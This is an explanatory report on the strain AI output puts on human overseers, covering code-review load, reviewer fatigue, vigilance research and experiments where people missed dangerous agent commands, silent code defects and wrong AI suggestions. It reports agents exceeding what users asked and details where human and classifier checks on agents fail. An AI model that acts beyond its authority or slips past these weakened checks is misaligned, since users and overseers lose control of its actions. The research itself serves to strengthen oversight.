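An overseer's workload depends on how many items arrive each hour, how long each takes to check and how difficult it is. Multiplying the first two gives the hours of work, and difficulty affects how tiring those hours are. Automation can lower one of these and raise another. For example, doctors who get only the uncertain cases from Doctronic's prescription system see fewer prescriptions but harder ones.

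Delays grow much faster than the workload once a reviewer is nearly fully occupied. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer:

Average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of items the reviewer can check in an hour, and the time in the system includes both the wait and the check itself. These are the results for someone who can handle 10 items an hour:

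| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average time in system | Average number of items in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Going from 5 arrivals to 9 increases the work by 80%, but each item then takes five times as long from arrival to completion. At 9 arrivals the reviewer still has about six idle minutes in an average hour, so a manager who looks only at hours worked may think there is room for more work.

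The formula assumes that items arrive randomly and independently, and that most checks are short while a few take very long. The wait would be shorter if arrivals were evenly spaced and longer if they were bunched. Larger teams sharing a queue also have shorter waits for the same workload per person. If two such reviewers share one queue with 18 arrivals an hour, the average time falls from an hour to about 32 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

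A reviewer who can't get help can still shorten the queue by spending less time on each item. If 9 items arrive an hour, cutting the average check from six minutes to four raises capacity from 10 items an hour to 15 and reduces the average time an item spends waiting and being checked from an hour to 10 minutes. Colleagues notice the faster service the same day, but a missed error may take months to surface.

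### A company that doubled its code output

The most detailed record of this pressure on reviewers comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

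The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. On the face of it, this is strong evidence against the prediction that more output strains overseers.

But the work of reviewing changed a great deal. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Combining that growth with the study's percentages gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

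| What a human reviewer did | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| Nothing (no human review) | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, which He and colleagues describe as a doubling of the load per reviewer. But a smaller share of pull requests got any human review, so the number each reviewer actually handled rose by only about 60% on these figures. Nearly all of that increase was in silent approvals, which roughly doubled, while the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

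A reviewer who silently approves a change may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. The study has no record of how long people spent reading. Some of its results suggest that reviewers engaged more with pull requests labelled as written by AI, which drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

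The delays roughly match what the queue formula predicts. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell sooner because more of them skipped commented review. The share of pull requests covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84% by the end, and the company had begun to approve some pull requests automatically. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by letting work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster at reviewing each change.

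### Whether reverts measure review quality

Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. It is unclear from the study whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

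As one check on quality, the researchers looked at what developers did in the week after completing a change. After AI-written changes, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busy repairing mistakes. The researchers treat all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

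Even a perfect count of defects wouldn't measure how well people review, because the number that reach users also depends on how many the authors write:

Defects released = defects written × share missed in review

Suppose developers working by hand put 4 defects into every 100 changes and reviewers miss half of them, so 2 get through. If AI lowers the number of defects to 2.5 but reviewers miss 80% of them, 2 still get through. Users are no worse off, but human review has become much weaker, so more defects would reach them if the AI's code got worse. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch. A flat revert rate is therefore a good sign for the company's software, but it doesn't show that people can check twice as much equally well.

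The company was also an unusually favourable case. It placed no limit on spending on AI tools, and the gains were concentrated in newer code. Developers chose when to start using AI, so how much it affected their output is uncertain, though this matters less for the figures on review.

Human review has also become less common in public code, but mostly for work by a few very productive people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from a person other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight, which suggests it comes from those who submit the most. Among "fleet operators", people who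 run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

### Mental fatigue among people who use AI

In March 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside published *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which reported a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had at some point felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The share ranged from about 9% in management to 26% in marketing, and was 18% among software developers.

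Overseeing AI agents was the most tiring way to use AI. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that people who did a lot of this oversight at work described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people who did little. Those who felt that AI had increased their workload were also more likely to report the fatigue.

Using AI for routine or repetitive tasks, however, was associated with less burnout, though not necessarily with less mental fatigue. The researchers use "burnout" to mean physical and emotional exhaustion, and attribute mental fatigue to overloaded attention and working memory. If they are right, the same tool could relieve workers of dull tasks but still leave them unable to think clearly. One of the researchers, Gabriella Kellerman, told UNLEASH in *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting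 your business* (2026) that employers who look only for signs of burnout will miss the problem.

A survey taken once can't show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. Companies may give the most AI agents to people who already have the most work, and a BCG partner told Axios that the team began the research partly because it saw the problem in people regarded as high performers. The survey has no answers from the same workers before they used AI, so some might have been just as tired without it. The question also covered any time in the past, so one bad afternoon counted the same as daily exhaustion. Its wording attributed the fatigue to AI, so respondents had to judge the cause themselves.

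The evidence linking the fatigue to mistakes is weaker still. People who reported the fatigue also reported 39% more major errors and 11% more minor ones, but these are their own estimates, and tired people may remember their errors better. In its summary, BCG writes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning similar workers different amounts of oversight work, then measuring their fatigue and the errors they miss.

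### Longer and fuller days at the office

For a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, Ye spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company and held more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that AI made the work more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling what had been pauses with work. And they kept several AI processes running while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

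The employees controlled their own pace and still ended up with more to do, often without their managers asking for it. Ye found that they enjoyed the momentum while working with AI but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Unlike pickers at a robotic station, they gave up their pauses voluntarily, because starting another task had become easy.

The study covered a single company, had no comparison group without AI, and was still in progress when Ranganathan and Ye described it, so it is better evidence of how work can expand than of how often it does. The software company that doubled its output saw a smaller change in the same direction. Its developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues think even this overstates the extra time,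 because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

Other evidence suggests that AI does not always make jobs bigger. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved office workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey of public employees in several countries, in which about 80% of AI users said it had made them more productive and only about 30% said more was now expected of them. In South Africa, however, where generative AI was most embedded in the work, more than 70% of users said it had changed the scope of their daily tasks, compared with around 40% in the other regions. Jobs may grow only after people come to rely on the tools, which a short experiment would miss.

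### Alerts on a submarine

In many jobs, the reviewer's capacity falls just when the work piles up, rather than staying fixed as assumed so far. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) discusses a submarine technician who operates the combat system and would also watch a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates anomalies and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. Some alerts concern a real intrusion, others an outdated printer, and some never clear because the fault was there when the system was installed.

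If the technician can handle 10 alerts an hour and 9 arrive, the queue is slow but stable. When the submarine enters crowded waters, the technician may have time for only 6, so the backlog grows by 3 an hour until the workload eases. An intrusion would also do the most damage then, since the crew may be unable to contact experts on shore.

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the crew's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it has changed course. When the crew is busy, the software would hold back low-value alerts and keep them for a later audit. They warn that the technician could learn to approve whatever gets through, so they want the software to require a full human review from time to time.

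Nobody has tried any of this on real crews. The paper contains no measurements of technicians and presents its central idea, that such data can predict when people review badly, as a "hypothesis rather than a result". It cites 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI on teams that monitor computer networks on land. These teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false alarms. By those figures, about 760 alerts a day are real and the teams have time for about 1,480. They could deal with every real alert if they knew which ones to open, so better sorting might help them more than extra staff.

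### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a rare case in which the ratio of people to machines has been published. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Agents respond to the cars' requests for guidance rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can accept or reject their advice. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services.

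A ratio of 43 cars to one person would be unworkable if that person had to watch every car, but it may be comfortable if the person only answers questions the cars send, depending on how often they send them. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens, and all of them refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

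Waymo's other figures at least limit how much help the agents can be giving. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only about 1.8 minutes on each ride. Most of the driving must therefore happen without their help, but the average doesn't show how busy they are when many cars need help at once.

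A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco for several hours on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to the congestion, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Wang (2026) reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

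The queue formula assumes independent arrivals, but here a single event made hundreds of cars send the same request at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that the stalled cars also got in one another's way. One unanswered request could therefore create others. Staffing that works on every ordinary day can fail badly during such an event. With 70 agents on duty, 1,500 simultaneous requests would leave each agent with about 21 cars.

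Much of the burden fell on people outside the company. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and at least once emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

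Waymo is responding partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. It introduced those requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Dropping some of them reduces the agents' workload but also removes a human check, though a fallible one. Markey's report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The report does not link that error to a heavy workload.

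### Who controls the queue

Waymo could lighten its agents' load by changing its own software. People who maintain open-source programs have much less control, because strangers can send them as many changes as they like. AI saves a newcomer hours of writing, but the maintainer still has to read the result. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the reviewers surveyed said that AI had increased the number of pull requests they received, and that low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers added to the pressure.

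Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers who had a lot of code to review, followed by a wider survey. Developers said that AI review improved speed and quality, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up. The most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. The software company StrongDM removes human review altogether, instructing its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". This eliminates the reviewers' workload but leaves the software's users to rely entirely on automated checks.

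The evidence supports the prediction that more output strains overseers, but no study here tests it under its stated conditions, in which the same number of people check the same share of the output. Employers rarely keep both constant. The software company added reviewers and let more changes through without human review, yet reviewers still approved about twice as many changes each without comment. This is some evidence that they checked less thoroughly. The prediction would have looked weaker if written comments had increased as fast as the number of changes.

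Workload can fall when the machine finishes routine work without asking anyone, or when software filters out false alarms. It rises when other people, or the overseers themselves, can start new work with almost no effort and someone still has to check each result. Technology affects how fast items arrive, but employers decide how many reviewers to pay for and which items can go unchecked. At the software company, the official target counted completed pull requests whether or not anyone had read them.

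## Vigilance and the detection of rare failures

A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code change. To find out, an employer could plant faulty changes and count how many the reviewer catches. The employer would also have to count how often the reviewer objects to changes that are fine, since someone who rejects everything catches every fault. In signal detection theory, both counts are used to estimate how well people can tell bad items from good ones and how readily they object. Psychologists have applied the theory to long watches since the early 1960s, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a task of this kind.

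### Sensitivity and threshold

Every item gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, such as an unfamiliar command or a faint shadow on an X-ray. Dangerous items produce more of this evidence on average, but some harmless items look worse than some dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response threshold, *t*, is how far above the average harmless item the evidence must be before the reviewer objects. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, then

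Share of dangerous items caught = Φ(*d′* − *t*)

Share of harmless items rejected = Φ(−*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | *d′* | *t* | Dangerous items caught | Harmless items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Reluctant to object | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Poor at telling items apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

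The reluctant reviewer and the poor one both miss half of the dangerous items and can be distinguished only by their false alarms. The reluctant reviewer could perform as well as the alert one by objecting more readily. The poor reviewer would have to reject half of all harmless items to catch 84% of the dangerous ones, and needs clearer information or more knowledge of what to look for.

A reviewer can also miss most dangerous items without being careless. Suppose 1 item in 100 is dangerous, and a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, of either kind. The best threshold is then

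*t* = *d′*/2 + ln(harmless items per dangerous item) / *d′* = 1 + ln(99)/2 ≈ 3.3

At that threshold, the reviewer misses about 90 of the 100 dangerous items in a set of 10,000 and wrongly rejects about 5 harmless ones. With a threshold of 1, the reviewer would miss only 16 but wrongly reject about 1,570.

This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and someone who weighs them that way will miss most rare disasters. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, the right threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 again.

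### Four causes of a missed failure

Researchers have studied four reasons why people miss failures:

| Cause | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | People detect fewer signals as a watch goes on | The threshold usually rises, and sensitivity may fall |
| Low-prevalence effect | People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare | The threshold rises, with little change in sensitivity |
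| Automation complacency | People check a usually reliable system less | They gather less evidence, so they tell good from bad less well |
| Automation bias | People accept a system's output over contrary evidence | The threshold moves with the system's output |

The study of the vigilance decrement began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the test Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand move in steps and had to report the occasional double step. They caught fewer of these after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to concentrate did nothing.

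Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a watch. Most studies find that people's threshold for reporting a signal rises. One explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions concluded that sensitivity falls too, by an average of about 0.7 on a standardised scale. Critics replied that the apparent fall in sensitivity could be an artefact. Someone who makes almost no false alarms at the start can't make many fewer later, so a higher threshold lowers only the number of signals caught. The formula shows this as a loss of sensitivity.

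People may also stop watching for a while because they look away or daydream. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses are artefacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, doesn't require a long watch or a fleeting signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a radiologist's image, unlike the brief signals in vigilance tests, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined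 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found a large rise in the threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true average is probably lower. Professional searchers did no better than novices.

The effect was stronger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that they were right to find nothing, which seems to make them more reluctant to report a target. An overseer who never learns about missed errors might therefore show a weaker effect than people in a laboratory. But a programmer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, even when the harm is only delayed.

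*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that automation complacency arises when other work competes for the overseer's attention. A complacent person may be alert and working hard on something else. Both experts and beginners are prone to it, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Lowering the person's threshold for reporting a failure, or making them better at spotting one, wouldn't help because they never look at the evidence.

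Automation bias can affect people who do look, leading them to miss problems that the system failed to flag and to follow wrong recommendations. They give the system more weight than its accuracy justifies. Some added reliance is reasonable, however. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* shows that a person working with a warning system should use a lower threshold after an alert than after silence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person.

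*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection experiment in which people who didn't know how often the automated detector raised false alarms became more willing to report a mine when it raised more of them, although mines were no more common. People who knew the false-alarm rate kept their threshold for reporting one roughly constant.

The causes of missed failures overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. A person who is tired, has seen only harmless requests, and works with a reliable system has at least three reasons to miss a dangerous request.

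### One dangerous command among routine requests

The AI company Anthropic tested this situation with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

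The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which one can work out the full table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
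| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the human or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 6 more than the 937 the classifier stopped alone, an improvement of about 0.6 percentage points, and 800 more than the human check alone.

The testers also did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, blocking only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it caught. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Commands that are hard for software to recognise as dangerous seem to be hard for people too, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often dangerous commands get past both.

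How much a person adds depends on the reviewer, however. One who could catch half of the commands the classifier let through would have added 58 to the joint total, raising it to about 94%. The study measured what typical testers did, which is a poor guide to what a specialist with time to investigate could do.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance stayed the same. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

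The fall in detection is large in relative terms, but most testers missed the command even when it came early. If every tester had been as alert as those who met the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. With shorter sessions alone, people would therefore still miss more than four-fifths of the commands.

The decline also has several possible explanations. Testers may have tired, as in Mackworth's experiment, or they may have learned from 50 harmless requests that danger was rare. They may also have begun to trust the agent and turned their attention to the coding task. Unless the dangerous command's position was random, the decline may also reflect that people who clicked through requests quickly reached their fiftieth sooner and were less careful all along.

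The false alarm rate would help show whether testers missed the danger or were reluctant to reject commands, but Anthropic reports only how they responded to the dangerous ones. If they also rejected 3% of harmless requests, their *d′* would have been about 0.8, meaning they could barely tell the two apart. If they rejected only 0.3%, it would have been about 1.6, and much of the problem would have been a high threshold for rejecting requests. A clearer display would help in the first case, and a reason to object more often would help in the second.

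The testers had no stake in the code, and a programmer whose own files are at risk might look harder. Research on visual search gives this some support, since the low-prevalence effect is weaker in motivated people. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few testers were consistently careful or all of them were occasionally lucky.

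Anthropic examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which the classifier made the decisions. These users had a stake in the outcome, but they also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or habits. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems hadn't flagged.

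Anthropic published the study when it made the classifier the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he noted that the classifier would have let through 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Whether software should replace human approval is partly a question of job design, but the human result alone is a serious warning about relying on people to approve actions one at a time.

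### What approval rates can measure

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic thinks that such a high rate suggests many users click without reading, but it also acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. An approval rate can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, as two invented reviewers show. Each handles 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

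| | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Reviewer who rejects 3% at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |

A reviewer who catches every harmful command and one who approves at random, catching almost none, can both approve 97% of requests. Testing reviewers with planted harmful commands therefore gives much better evidence of their vigilance than their approval rates do.

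Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, which shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. But plans may also be easier to object to, because the user knows what the program is for and may prefer a different approach. Plans probably contain something worth changing far more often than single commands contain something dangerous. The gap between 3% and 39% fits the low-prevalence effect, but a perfectly attentive reviewer could produce a similar gap.

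Some dangerous requests are also hard to recognise even with careful reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let agents act without asking each time. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A person who can't see the consequences has low sensitivity from the first request, even when rested and motivated.

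People who check one kind of output carefully don't necessarily check another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, though they may know of more incidents because they use agents more. Awareness of the danger evidently isn't enough to make developers review actions closely.

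Wu and colleagues also cite usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped checking every step to watch for signs that the whole task was going wrong. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only for failures that become visible before they do harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep the work moving rather than trust.

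### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

Permission requests call for quick decisions, but people also miss errors when they have time to investigate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 programmers each received six short Python tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it failed the automatic checks with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

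Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with one further case excluded because it had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers how sure they were would therefore have given little warning of these failures.

Few of these misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, for example by reading the code, running it or asking the agent about it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where these efforts stopped:

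| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed another two by less direct routes.)

The largest loss came between running any check and running one that could expose the defect. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero. Someone who never thinks of that test has low sensitivity to the defect, however hard they work.

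Participants who described themselves as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If overseers lose programming skill through disuse, they would presumably also get worse at choosing tests, though this experiment didn't follow anyone over time.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Those who caught a defect also needed time to repair it, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checking leads to more catches. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with careful reading but could have other explanations.

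The researchers used the visible failures to look for complacency. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. But the group with a task in between had only six people, and some defects were much harder to catch than others, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive, and participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one.

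Learning their results may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised defects more often when they checked. Practice with the tasks could explain some of this gain, as could knowing that the study contained traps. One participant said the low stakes had made extra effort seem unnecessary, which may also have affected Anthropic's testers.

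### Wrong advice about mammograms

The programmers had to find the fault themselves, whereas a radiologist who receives an AI suggestion has to weigh it against what the image shows. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

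| Experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the software suggested a wrong one. The low-prevalence effect can't easily explain this, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also didn't have to notice a brief signal. The result fits automation bias better, although radiologists who trusted the software may also have looked less closely at the images, which would be complacency.

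Experience clearly gave people some protection. In a more recent randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). But the residents read written cases rather than images, and the sample was so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

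These figures don't mean that radiologists should work without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them worse than no advice. Which effect wins depends on how often the software is right. Let *u* be a reader's accuracy alone, *a* the accuracy with a right suggestion and *b* the accuracy with a wrong one. The software helps overall only if the share of its suggestions that are right is greater than

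(*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If an inexperienced reader working alone would grade 70% of mammograms correctly (an invented figure), software with the effects in the table would have to be right more than 84% of the time to improve the reader's accuracy. The simulated product was right in only 70% of the last 40 cases. A real product should do better, but readers might also trust it more.

### Does rarity make overseers miss more?

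The experiments differ a great deal in how common the failures were:

| Study | How common the failures were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more harmless requests | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |

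Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. Yan's figures imply that people who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. Comparing only this result with Anthropic's would suggest that people catch far more failures when failures are common.

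But a purchase that nobody requested is also easier for most people to understand than a computer command, and a session with 18 decisions leaves little time for fatigue. Another group of Yan's participants first set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, and then received about 11 requests each instead of 18. Despite receiving fewer requests, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that saw every request. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

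Visual search studies therefore strongly support the prediction that overseers miss rare failures, but work with AI agents supports it only indirectly. None of these experiments varied how often an AI system failed while keeping the failures the same. The results from Anthropic's testers more directly support the prediction that people do worse as a session goes on, though the reservation about people who click quickly still applies. A better experiment would put identical dangerous commands at random points in long sessions, make them common for some people and rare for others, and record how often everyone rejects harmless requests. It would also need to use people's own projects, because a tester with nothing to lose may reasonably set a high threshold for rejecting commands.

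## Incentives, liability and blame

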